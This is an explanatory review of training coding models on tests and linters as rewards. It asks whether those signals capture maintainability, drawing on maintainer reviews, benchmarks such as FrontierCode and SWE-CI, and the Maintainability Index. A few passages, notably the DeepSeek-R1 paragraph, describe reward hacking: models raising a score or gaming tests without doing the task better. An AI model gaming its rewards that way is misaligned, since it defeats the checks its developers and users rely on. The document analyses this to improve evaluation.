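# Tests and linters as rewards for coding models, and human judgements of maintainability

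## How coding models are trained, and what maintainability means

Coding models are language models that write and change computer programs. Early ones mostly completed lines that a programmer had started typing. Current ones mostly work as agents. A user describes a bug or a missing feature, and the model reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands and returns a set of changes. Developers train these models largely on signals that a computer can produce without human help, above all whether the resulting program passes its tests.

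People who look after software for years have to reread the code, work out why it behaves as it does, and alter it when requirements change. Maintainability is how easily someone can understand code and change it later without breaking it. Two programs can pass the same tests and still differ greatly in maintainability, which raises the question of how learning mainly from tests affects the maintainability of a model's code.

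### Tests, linters and code review

A test is a small program that runs a piece of code and checks the result. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy's `kernS` function crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The test that came with the fix calls `kernS` on that text and checks that the answer equals 2x/(x−1). The test fails before the fix and passes after it. Developers collect such tests in a test suite, which they run after each change to check that the new behaviour is correct and the existing behaviour still works.

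A static analyser inspects code without running it. The most common kind, the linter, warns about suspected errors and departures from style, such as an unused variable or a function with too many branches. Counting these warnings produces a number, as does running a test suite.

A change to an existing codebase is submitted as a patch, which lists the lines to remove and the lines to add. A developer submits a patch for review by opening a pull request. In code review, one or more of the project's maintainers read the patch and may merge it (accept it into the project), ask for changes or reject it. They can do any of these for reasons that no tool has reported.

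SWE-bench Verified, the best-known benchmark that grades by tests, consists of 500 human-checked problems from the public issue lists of 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the issue text and the codebase but not the tests, and it succeeds if its patch makes the issue's tests pass without breaking tests that passed before. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the leading system had reached 97% by 1 September 2026. By then, OpenAI had stopped reporting its own scores. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons: many of the problems that models still failed had faulty tests, and models had seen some of the solutions in training.

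### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a model to increase a number, the reward. Researchers call it a verifiable reward if an automatic check computes it. To train a model on code, researchers give it a programming problem that comes with tests. The model writes several solutions, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. Researchers run the tests on each solution, then adjust the model's internal weights so that solutions like the passing ones become more likely and solutions like the failing ones less likely. They then repeat the process with the next problem.

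The reward can be a short program. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes one in under thirty lines of Python. It writes the model's code and the tests into a temporary folder, runs the tests with a three-second limit, and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails or the time runs out. It does not examine how the model wrote the code. The reward is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the quality developers want.

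*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an influential reasoning model, describes this kind of reward for competition problems. Software runs the model's program against a fixed set of test cases, and a second reward of equal weight covers the format of the answer. The developers did not use reward models, which are trained to output a score, in this part of training because they had observed that a model under heavy training learns to raise such a score without doing the task better. This is called reward hacking. Models can game tests too, but having to produce the right output leaves them less room to do so.

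Developers have since extended the method from puzzles to whole codebases. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training tasks in the SWE-bench format. Each task has a description, a working copy of the project, and two groups of tests, one that should start passing and one that should keep passing. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents an open recipe from Amazon that trains a model in eight consecutive stages. Most of the verifiable rewards come early. The most easily gamed reward, a judge's preference on open-ended answers, comes last so that the model spends less time training on it. In the coding-agent stage, the reward comes from running tests.

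*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, recommends test execution as the primary reward for resolving issues when a project has tests. It also counts the output of other analysis tools among verifiable rewards, so a linter's report can be used as a reward too.

Some developers reward more than passing tests. In the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the makers of the Cursor code editor describe a reward that reflects correctness, succinctness and conformity to software engineering principles, with auxiliary rewards for coding style. Before any reinforcement learning starts, a model has also learned from a vast quantity of code, much of it written by people who cared how it read. Complaints about test-based training are therefore about the main training signal, among several. Tests and linters also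 affect a model's output after training, since an agent can run both while it works and revise its patch until the errors disappear.

### What maintainability means

The usual reference is ISO/IEC 25010 (2023), an international standard that divides the quality of a software product into nine characteristics. One of them, functional suitability, includes correctness, which means that the product gives accurate results to its intended users. Performance efficiency, security and maintainability are separate characteristics. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2025) uses the same standard to compare research on model-written code with practitioners' concerns. Security took up about a third of the literature reviewed and maintainability about a sixth, but practitioners in the study's two industry workshops prioritised maintainability and readability.

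A draft ISO/IEC companion standard on measurement (2026) treats maintainability as the capability of a product to let its intended maintainers modify it effectively and efficiently. It has five parts: modularity, reusability, analysability, modifiability and testability. The debate about coding models is mostly about analysability and modifiability, and Kadam's review relies on the same two. Analysability is how well someone can find the cause of a failure, locate the part that needs changing, and foresee what else a change would affect. Modifiability is how well they can then make the change without introducing defects or making the product worse. Maintainability also depends on who the intended maintainers are, because code that one team finds easy to change may be hard for another team to understand.

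Maintainability is easy to confuse with correctness, readability and consistent style. A shop's billing program might have the sales tax rate, 0.2, written separately in nine functions. The program is correct because it produces the right invoices. It is readable, at least one function at a time, because each function is short and clear. Its names and spacing follow the project's house style. But if the government changes the rate, someone has to find all nine places, and if they miss one, some customers will get a wrong invoice.

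Readability contributes to maintainability, since nobody can safely change code they cannot follow, but the billing program shows that readability alone isn't enough. House style contributes less. It is a partly arbitrary local agreement, and well-organised code can violate it.

Mergeability, meaning whether a project's maintainers would accept a patch as it stands, is broader than maintainability. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the company Cognition that grades patches by this standard. It checks whether a patch solves the problem, avoids breaking anything, passes the build and lint checks, includes good tests, stays within the scope of the request, and is good-quality code. It treats readability and style as qualities that would not necessarily block a merge, so a mergeable patch can be less maintainable than it might have been. Maintainers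 may also reject a patch that leaves the code in excellent order if it rewrites files that nobody asked the contributor to touch.

Two direct ways to measure maintainability are to have experienced developers read and judge the code, and to time a later change, either one that arises naturally or one set as a task. The ISO/IEC draft measures modifiability by dividing the actual time for each modification by the time expected for that type of modification, so a result below 1 means the work went faster than expected. It also measures the share of modifications that developers finished on time without causing a failure.

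Expert ratings of maintainability may disagree with measurements of how long changes take. A reviewer might mark code down for an awkward structure that doesn't hinder the next change, or admire a neat design that the next change doesn't fit. Neither measure is obviously the true one, because an expert tries to judge the whole range of changes that could plausibly come, while timing covers only the changes that were made, by the particular people who made them.

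The draft standard also lists measures that take less effort and can be automated: the share of modules with branching below a chosen limit, the share that follow coding rules, and, under testability, the share of test cases passed. On the widest reading of the standard, a test result is therefore by definition a small part of maintainability, though it is not among the draft's measures of analysability or modifiability.

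### The LOG_WARNING example

Lu and colleagues describe a case in which two pieces of code behave identically and differ in maintainability. The project, jsonschema, is in C++. The task asks for a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, through which the program should print all its warnings. The function adds the prefix `warning:` and sends the text to standard error, a channel that programs use for diagnostics and keep separate from their ordinary output. Some of the warnings run over several lines. With the messages shortened, the maintainer's preferred form looks like this:

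```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n"
              << "third line\n";
```

Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote this form instead:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
std::cerr << "third line\n";
```

In C++, `<<` sends the text on its right to the stream on its left. A stream is a destination for text, such as the terminal or a file. A semicolon ends the instruction. In the preferred form, the first line calls `LOG_WARNING()`, which prints the prefix and returns a stream, and then sends the first message to that stream. The line has no semicolon, so the instruction continues, and the second and third lines of text go to the same stream, whichever one it is.

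The model's first line does the same thing but ends the statement with a semicolon. The next line starts a new statement that writes directly to `std::cerr`, the C++ name for standard error, and the last line does the same. As long as `LOG_WARNING()` returns `std::cerr`, all the text goes to the same place in the same order. A user sees no difference, and both versions pass a test that compares the printed text.

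The model's version is correct only while `LOG_WARNING()` and `std::cerr` are the same stream. This assumption is in the code that calls the function, where a maintainer editing the function in its own file has no reason to look. If the maintainer later redirects warnings to a log file, the preferred form needs only one edit to `LOG_WARNING()` to move the whole message. In the model's form, the same edit sends the first line to the file but leaves the other two on the terminal, and the compiler raises no error. Someone then has to find and fix every multi-line warning in the program, although the purpose of the task was to put decisions about warnings in one place. The benchmark therefore requires the preferred form for merging.

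A judgement about maintainability is always partly a forecast about changes that nobody has made yet, so it is hard to score when a model submits its code. In this case, the redirection may never happen, and then the model's version causes no problems. A project could also write a lint rule against direct use of `std::cerr`, but only once someone had thought of the problem.

### The central argument

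The case for changing how developers reward coding models runs through five premises to a conclusion.

1. Tests do not measure maintainability. A test result depends on what the code does when it runs, so two programs with the same behaviour get the same result however differently their authors organised them.
2. Static analysers measure little of it. This claim is weaker, because an analyser does inspect the code itself and can pick up some symptoms of poor organisation. The premise is that it misses most of what maintainers care about.
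3. Maintainability matters to later work. If badly organised code caused no extra effort or errors, or if models could cheaply untangle it whenever the need arose, neglecting it would do little harm.
4. Training on tests and linter reports leaves maintainability neglected. This does not follow merely from the limits of the measurements. A model might pick up good design as a by-product of learning to pass difficult tests, or retain it from the human-written code it learned from earlier.
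5. Models that grade code share the bias. The obvious repair is to have a judge model, a language model that grades or compares pieces of code, score each solution for quality. That repair achieves little if judge models overlook the same things as tests and linters.
6. So the reward needs another ingredient, one that carries information about how easily people can understand and change the code. It might come from a rubric (a written list of grading criteria) that maintainers draw up, or from the measured difficulty of a later change.

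## Code that passes the tests but that maintainers reject

Part of the first premise, that tests do not measure maintainability, is true by definition, because a test result depends only on what the code does. How often this matters is an empirical question. If maintainers would accept almost every patch that passes its tests, test results would still be a good proxy for maintainability. To find out, someone has to judge passing code by another standard.

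### How often maintainers turn down passing patches

In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had four active maintainers review patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx and one the testing framework pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to check whether the tests were screening out good work.

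The reviews took place on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood at the time of each issue. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason. They also estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. METR deleted stray debugging files before the review and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the models to tidy up or write tests.

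Reviewers are inconsistent, so some rejections would happen even if every patch were good. To estimate how many, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged at the time. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average they rated the human patches about 90% of the way to mergeable, so much of the disagreement seems to have been about finishing touches.

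METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline:

adjusted merge rate = share of problems with an accepted patch ÷ 0.68

Suppose a model's patches pass the tests on 58% of problems and maintainers accept them on 23%, which is roughly what METR's published gaps imply for the average model. The raw gap is 58 − 23 = 35 points. The adjustment divides 23 by 0.68, which gives 34, so the adjusted gap is 58 − 34 = 24 points. METR's averages are 34.9 points raw and 24.2 adjusted, with a standard error of 2.7 on the adjusted figure. According to METR's summary, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches, even after the adjustment. In this example, the adjusted share is a little over 40%.

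The calculation counts every patch that failed the tests as a rejection. This looks reasonable, because the maintainers read 31 failing patches covering 27 problems, and the tests had wrongly failed a valid patch on only one of those problems.

The baseline is a weaker point, because METR treated the 68% as exact in its error estimates even though it was measured on only 47 patches and has a margin of about 13 points either way. Across that range, the adjusted gap in the worked example would vary from about 16 to 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which were already in their projects. That would have raised the baseline and made the models look worse than they were. Still, none of this seems large enough to remove the gap. METR also tried a more forgiving criterion, which accepted a patch if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable.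 About 85% of the human patches reached 80%, but the models' adjusted scores were still only about half of their test scores.

METR is much less sure that the gap is growing. Across the five models, the adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5, which is not significant at the 5% level. Among only the models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the estimate has the opposite sign, with the merge rate rising faster. The evidence for the gap itself is much stronger, because it appears in all three projects, at 18.3 points in scikit-learn and 23.3 in Sphinx.

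METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, the automatic builds, tests and lint checks that a project normally runs on each submission. The patches were small, with the human solutions changing about 17 lines on average, which leaves less room for poor design than a large feature would. The newest of the five models is now more than a year old.

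### Faults that better tests would catch, and faults that they would not

Not every rejection of a passing patch is evidence that tests miss maintainability. METR sorted the maintainers' reasons into three main groups: "core functionality" (the patch does not fix the issue or has bugs), "breaks other code", and "code quality" (verbose code, departures from the project's standards and similar complaints). Patches in the first two groups are incorrect, and someone could in principle write tests that catch them, so these rejections show that the test suites were incomplete. Only the code-quality rejections concern something that tests cannot measure, and even they include matters of house style that have little to do with maintainability.

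The maintainers' mix of reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had more patches accepted, but more of its passing patches also had core faults. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, but test results alone would have made it look about equal to Claude Sonnet 4.5, since the maintainers had 61 passing patches to review from GPT-5 and 63 from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

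Inadequate tests are common outside METR's sample too. Kadam cites research that found tests accepting an incorrect patch in 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified problems. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the harder benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, experienced engineers said the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was tests that covered too little. More thorough tests would therefore close part of the gap METR found.

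*Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts the programs that pass tests but fail a separate check on how the code is organised. It uses 21 small C++ codebases. Each comes with a request that reads like an ordinary engineering ticket, a hidden set of tests, and a hidden structural check for one aspect of maintainability, such as reusing existing code or keeping a change in one place. Each task is designed so that a maintainable solution and a tempting shortcut both produce the right behaviour. The paper evaluates 23 configurations of models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families, some as agents and some prompted directly.

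In the simplest task, a program needs a function `add` that works for several types of number, which arrive over three successive requests. Most configurations wrote a separate copy for each type:

```cpp
int add(int a, int b) { return a + b; }
double add(double a, double b) { return a + b; }
```

The structural check requires a single definition that covers every type:

```cpp
template <typename T>
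T add(T a, T b) { return a + b; }
```

Here `T` stands for whatever type the caller uses, so supporting another type needs no new code. With separate copies, each new type needs its own copy, and any later correction must be made in every copy. Both versions add numbers correctly and pass the tests. Zhu and colleagues report that 17 of the 23 configurations wrote separate copies.

The 23 configurations and 21 tasks make 483 outcomes:

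| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Passed the tests and the structural check | 36.2% |
| Passed the tests, failed the structural check | 13.3% |
| Failed the tests only | 31.5% |
| Failed both | 10.4% |
| Did not compile | 8.7% |

Of the 239 programs that passed the tests, 64 (27%) failed the structural check. The headline figure, that models solved only 36.2% of the tasks, is little evidence for or against the premise, because most of the failures were ordinary correctness failures.

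The 27% comes from tasks chosen to contain a tempting shortcut, so it is not an estimate for everyday programming. Zhu and colleagues report that three of the 21 tasks produced 48 of the 64 cases, but a table in the same paper gives lower counts for individual tasks, so the exact spread is unclear. The checks are fairly crude. In one task, a program already has code that reads and validates search filters, and the model is asked to make it accept a shorthand such as `status=open, priority=3`. To detect a model that writes a second parser when it could have reused the first, the check searches the new code for text such as `std::stoi`, the C++ function that turns text into a number. Zhu and colleagues tried each check on intended solutions, shortcuts and near misses, but they do not report asking independent maintainers whether they agreed with the verdicts, and some C++ programmers would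 probably accept four one-line copies of `add`.

The study also found that success fell from 53.5% on tasks with a single request to 20.6% on tasks where later requests build on the model's earlier code. This fits the idea that structure matters most when code has to keep changing, but much of the fall came from broken behaviour, and longer tasks give any programmer more chances to break something. The agents could read the project but not run anything, so they couldn't test their work as they normally would.

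Human preferences among finished programs are harder to come by. Szych and Schwerk (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, had three models each write a program that builds an evolutionary tree from DNA sequences. They scored the results with seven tests and with SonarQube, a widely used static analyser, and invited developers to review one program from each model. The invitation, which they posted on LinkedIn, brought in ten responses. At the end, the developers chose which program they would take if they had to work on it:

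| Model | Tests passed (of 7) | SonarQube maintainability grade | SonarQube's estimated time to fix issues | Developers who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | A | 41 minutes | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | A | 27 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | A | 64 minutes | 0 |

Szych and Schwerk emphasise that developers preferred Claude's program to DeepSeek's, even though DeepSeek's was better on both automatic measures. With only ten people, this is very weak evidence. If developers had no real preference between those two, six or more of the ten would still pick Claude's about 38% of the time. The fact that nobody chose GPT-4.1's program is slightly stronger evidence, since this would happen only about 2% of the time if all three were equally attractive. GPT-4.1's program passed twice as many tests as Claude's, but the reviewers complained of chaotic structure, poor comments and settings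 written directly into the code. SonarQube gave all three programs the same grade, though its repair estimate did rank GPT-4.1's last.

### Grading by a maintainer's standard

Having maintainers read every patch is slow and expensive. FrontierCode, the benchmark from Cognition that contains the `LOG_WARNING` task, is an attempt to write down their standards once and apply them automatically. Lu and colleagues worked with more than 20 maintainers, drawing on 36 open-source projects. The maintainers wrote 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. For every task they drew up a weighted rubric, and the grading system checks a patch against it in several ways:

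- Hidden tests check the behaviour. On complex tasks, where a good solution may use different function names or error messages, a language model first adapts the tests to fit the patch.
- Commands run the project's own build, lint and style checks.
- The system runs the tests that the agent wrote against the old code, where they must fail. A test that already passes before the fix tells a maintainer nothing about the fix.
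- Scope checks limit which files the patch may touch and how much it may change. For finer limits, such as staying inside one function, a language model reads the change.
- A judge model compares the patch with a written criterion for style, readability or design and gives it a score, which has to reach a threshold.

The maintainers marked each criterion as a blocker if failing it would stop them from merging the patch, and otherwise as a non-blocker. Incorrect behaviour is the most obvious blocker, but others concern poor performance, edits outside the scope of the task or, as in the `LOG_WARNING` task, the way the code is written. Non-blockers cover qualities such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Suppose the blockers on a task carry 6 points out of 10, a non-blocking style criterion 3 and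 a readability criterion 1. A patch that meets everything except the style criterion scores 70%. The share of patches that maintainers would merge is at least as high as the average score, because patches that fail a blocker score zero and the rest score at most 100%.

The maintainers tested each rubric for gaps before using it. Acting as a lazy or adversarial programmer, the maintainer who wrote each task tried to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong solution. They also wrote a valid solution very different from the reference one, to see whether the rubric would unfairly reject it, and then four solutions of varying quality, to check that the scores spread out. Lu and colleagues report an 81% lower rate of false positives (bad patches that pass) than on SWE-Bench Pro. Elsewhere in the same announcement, they use the 81% figure for misclassifications in general, which would include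 good patches that fail.

The first scores, in June 2026, were low. Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 (called Main) and 13.4% on the hardest 50. On those 50, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%.

By October 2026 the best score on Main was 54.6%, from Claude Opus 5.5, but this is for a revised version of the benchmark, 1.1. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a summary by a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that version 1.1 gives zero to any run in which the agent consulted a source containing the solution. A rule like that can only lower scores, so the rise from 34.3% probably does reflect better models, but the two figures are not strictly comparable. Version 2.0 differs much more. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes tasks from more projects and stricter criteria for design and correctness. The reference solutions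 change 89% more lines on average than those in 1.1. Cognition published both scores for six models:

| Model | Version 1.1 (Main) | Version 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |

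A score on 1.1 can't be converted into a score on 2.0, because the models scored between 9 and 26 points lower on 2.0. Six models that were within 8 points of one another on 1.1 were spread over 22 points on 2.0, which suggests that the larger tasks and stricter criteria reveal differences that the smaller tasks did not.

Cognition has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Devin, a coding agent, and trains SWE-2. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the model with its score on version 1.1 of the benchmark, which was within a point of Claude Fable 5.1's at a 64% lower cost. Epoch AI takes its figures from Cognition's leaderboard, so they are not an independent measurement. Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them, which also stops outsiders from examining the rubrics. However, Cognition also published SWE-2's fall from third of the six models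 to last on version 2.0, and a company biasing the benchmark towards its own product would be unlikely to choose that result. The fall might mean that SWE-2 had become unusually well suited to the earlier tasks, although three other models also dropped by about 20 points.

The part of the grading most directly related to maintainability also depends on a judge model. The maintainers wrote the criteria, but they do not read each patch. How closely judge models agree with developers is a separate problem.

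A buyer can learn more from FrontierCode than from a test score about whether a patch is ready to merge. But it is weaker evidence for the first premise, because a score of zero may come from a bug, a failed build or a badly placed line of code. As Kadam points out, a score that includes correctness does not isolate maintainability. METR's breakdown of reasons for rejection and the structural checks of Zhu and colleagues are better suited to isolating it, despite their smaller scale.

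### Saturated tests and what companies report

The models in METR's study passed the tests on somewhat more than half of the problems. The leading system now scores 97% on SWE-bench Verified, so tests of this kind can hardly distinguish the best models, and any remaining differences must lie mostly in things the tests don't measure. Nobody has repeated METR's reviews with models that score this high, so it isn't known how many of the newer patches maintainers would accept.

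OpenAI dropped the benchmark on 23 February 2026, partly because models had seen some of the solutions in training. That exposure could also make METR's figures understate the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers on unfamiliar problems. A model that remembers the merged patch may reproduce the maintainers' own code, which would pass the tests and satisfy the reviewers.

At the time, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. Within eight months, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited the benchmark, using an automatic filter that flagged 286 suspicious tasks and two closer reviews of those tasks. AI agents supervised by humans judged 200 to be broken, and a panel of software engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is unsound and has withdrawn its recommendation. Some tests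 require details that the task never mentioned and so reject correct solutions, while others accept incomplete ones. OpenAI attributes many of these faults to how such benchmarks are made. The original developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, not to define what any acceptable solution must do. Anyone who takes rewards from the same kind of project history faces the same faults.

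A test score could still carry some information about maintainability if more capable models tend to write better-organised code, and there is some evidence that they do. Kadam ran thirteen current models on the same benchmarks and found that maintainability, as measured there, rose with capability. But the relationship is loose for any particular pair of models, as METR's comparison of GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrates.

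Kadam also reviewed what the companies publish when they release a model and found that most report no measure of code quality beyond correctness. A few give results for security or speed. The closest measure to maintainability is FrontierCode, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI now report. Mistral has published blind human ratings of "coding quality", and OpenAI has reported how often a model makes unrequested edits. No company reports how complex its models' code is or how many lint warnings it triggers, although a static analyser could easily produce both figures.

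## What linters and code metrics measure, and what they miss

The second premise is that static analysers measure little of maintainability. Whether it holds depends on which features of code they check and whether those features affect how easy the code is to change.

### Errors, style and structure

An analyser's report usually combines error checks, style rules and structural measures. Error checks flag probable mistakes. For example, MyPy, a type checker for Python, works out what kind of value each part of a program handles and reports mismatches, such as text passed to a function that needs a number. Style rules cover matters such as layout and naming. Structural measures describe how the code is organised, such as how many branches a function has, how much code is duplicated and which files depend on which.

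Pylint, one of the most widely used Python linters, sorts its findings into conventions (style), refactoring (needlessly complicated structure), warnings (questionable usage) and errors. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) ran it on 65,663 programs that 73 models had written for LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. Claude Opus 4's correct solutions to medium-difficulty problems averaged 9.8 findings each, of which 8.3 were about conventions and only 0.7 about structure. Conventions made up the largest share for most of the other models too, so a model that lowers its Pylint count probably does so mostly by tidying its style.

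Error checks reward code for having no errors, even if it is badly designed. A type checker finds nothing wrong with the billing program that has the sales tax rate written separately in nine functions, because all nine use 0.2 correctly as a number. Moving the rate into one shared constant would solve the maintenance problem, but the type checker would report no errors either way. Declared types do help maintainers, because they record what a function expects and let the checker list the callers that no longer fit when someone changes the function.

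Error checks are also an unreliable guide to whether finished code works. In *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?*, Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues (2025) used SonarQube to compare GPT-4o's Python solutions with human ones from APPS, a collection of practice and contest problems. The odds that SonarQube would report a bug in GPT-4o's code were less than 1% of the odds for the human code. When the researchers ran 15 solutions of each kind, all 15 human solutions passed their tests, but only 8 of the 15 that GPT-4o wrote from a plain request did.

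A style rule can require variable names to be lowercase words joined by underscores, but it cannot check that a variable called `tax_rate` holds a tax rate. Severity labels don't help much either. SonarQube marked a "critical" maintainability issue in one of the human solutions because the first line imported a library in a way that breaks SonarQube's rules. The program never used the library, so deleting that line would have fixed the problem.

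Structural measures come closest to measuring what maintainers call design. The best known is cyclomatic complexity, the number of decision points in a piece of code plus one, so a function with three `if` statements scores 4. Duplication detectors search for repeated passages, but they usually ignore very short ones to avoid reporting every common phrase, so they would probably miss the nine copies of the tax rate.

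### The Maintainability Index

Several studies of model-written code rely on a formula that combines structural measures into one number, the Maintainability Index. Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill (2024), in *Ghost Echoes Revealed*, trace it to a 1992 proposal by Oman and Hagemeister, who chose its constants to fit large projects at Hewlett-Packard. Without its optional term for comments, the formula is:

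index = 171 − 5.2 ln(V) − 0.23 C − 16.2 ln(L)

Here C is cyclomatic complexity, L is the number of lines, ln is the natural logarithm and V is Halstead volume. Halstead volume is calculated from the code's symbols, which are either operators, such as `+` and `=`, or operands, such as variables and numbers. A function with N symbols, of which n are distinct, has a volume of N × log₂(n). For example, a function with 50 symbols, 32 of them distinct, has a volume of 50 × 5 = 250.

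Suppose that function has a complexity of 4 and is 20 lines long. The volume term is 5.2 × 5.52 = 28.7, the complexity term is 0.23 × 4 = 0.9, and the line term is 16.2 × 3.00 = 48.5. Subtracting all three from 171 leaves 92.8. In 2011 Microsoft built a version into its Visual Studio editor that multiplies the result by 100/171 and replaces negative scores with zero, so scores run from 0 to 100. The function scores 54.3 on that scale, well inside Microsoft's green band, which starts at 20.

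The index depends far more on length than on branching:

| Function | Index | Rescaled to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume 250, complexity 4, 20 lines | 92.8 | 54.3 |
| The same, with complexity 20 | 89.2 | 52.1 |
| The same, with twice the volume and lines | 78.0 | 45.6 |

Five times the complexity, which most programmers would notice at once, costs about 2 points on Microsoft's scale. Doubling the length costs almost 9.

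Names have no effect at all. These two functions get the same score:

```python
def total_with_tax(price, tax_rate):
    tax = price * tax_rate
    return price + tax
```

```python
def a(b, c):
    d = b * c
    return b + d
```

Each name in the first function has one counterpart in the second, which appears equally often. The two functions therefore have the same total number of symbols and the same number of distinct symbols, n, so their volume is the same. Renaming also adds no branches or lines. The same is true for a program of any size, as long as different variables get different letters. If two unrelated variables were given the same letter, the code would become more confusing, but n would fall and the score would rise very slightly.

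This can lead the index to underrate models' code as well as overrate it. *code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model rewrote a program and renamed the variables `ml` and `mlt` to `max_length` and `current_length`. Most readers would welcome the change, but the renaming by itself does not raise the program's score on the index.

The tax example is more damaging because it concerns design directly. Suppose each of the nine functions uses 0.2 once. Replacing the number with a shared constant, `SALES_TAX_RATE`, swaps one operand for another and leaves each function's volume, complexity and length unchanged. Each function's score therefore stays the same, although changing the tax rate now takes one edit instead of nine.

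Some tools use a variant of the Maintainability Index that rewards comments by adding 50 × sin(√(2.4R)), where R is the ratio of comments to code. This can add up to 50 points before rescaling, or 29 points on the 100-point scale, which is more than most realistic changes to the code itself would add. A comment that repeats the line below it counts as much as one that explains a difficult decision. Because only some tools use this variant, two studies that both report a "Maintainability Index" may be measuring rather different things.

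### Model code against human code

*SWE-CI*, a benchmark that Chen, Xu and colleagues introduced in March 2026, applies a style score and the index to the same code. It has 100 tasks from 68 Python projects. Each task starts from an earlier version of a project, and the goal is to match what the project could do an average of 233 days and 71 commits (saved sets of changes) later. Two agents, normally running on the same model, work on the task for up to 20 rounds. In each round, the first agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and the second edits the code to meet them.

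Chen and colleagues compared each model's code with the human developers' code on the tasks that the model solved. Code from 15 of the 20 models scored better than the human code on Pylint, but code from all 20 scored worse on the Maintainability Index. They conclude that model code tends to be "superficially clean but intrinsically complex".

The result is strikingly consistent across all 20 models, but it is hard to explain because the paper does not name its variant of the index or the tool that computed it. If the variant includes comments, the human code may have scored higher partly because it had more of them. If it doesn't, the result may mostly reflect the length of files or functions, since complexity has so little weight. Splitting a long file into several short ones usually raises the average score, whether or not it improves the design.

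The models also changed fewer lines than the human developers did. Chen and colleagues interpret the developers' extra lines as investment in abstraction and modularity. But they instructed the editing agent to make only necessary changes and not to expand the scope on its own, so the models had been told not to make that investment. The human developers may also have spent some of those months on work the benchmark's tests do not cover.

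SWE-CI's main score, EvoScore, avoids static measures altogether. After each round i, the benchmark calculates a progress figure aᵢ, the share of the gap in passing tests that the agents have closed. It is negative if they have broken more tests than they fixed. EvoScore is a weighted average of these figures:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱaᵢ ÷ Σ γⁱ

With γ = 1, every round counts equally. A higher γ gives later rounds more weight, on the theory that bad early decisions slow an agent down later. Suppose one agent closes 60% of the gap in the first round and none in the second, while another closes 30% in the first and reaches a total of 80% in the second. The first agent scores higher with γ = 1 (0.60 to 0.55), but the second scores higher with γ = 2 (0.63 to 0.60).

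A model may get a high EvoScore because its code was easy to extend, or because it is good at hard programming tasks. Chen and colleagues do not report whether code with a better Maintainability Index led to better results in later rounds, which would have tested the index directly.

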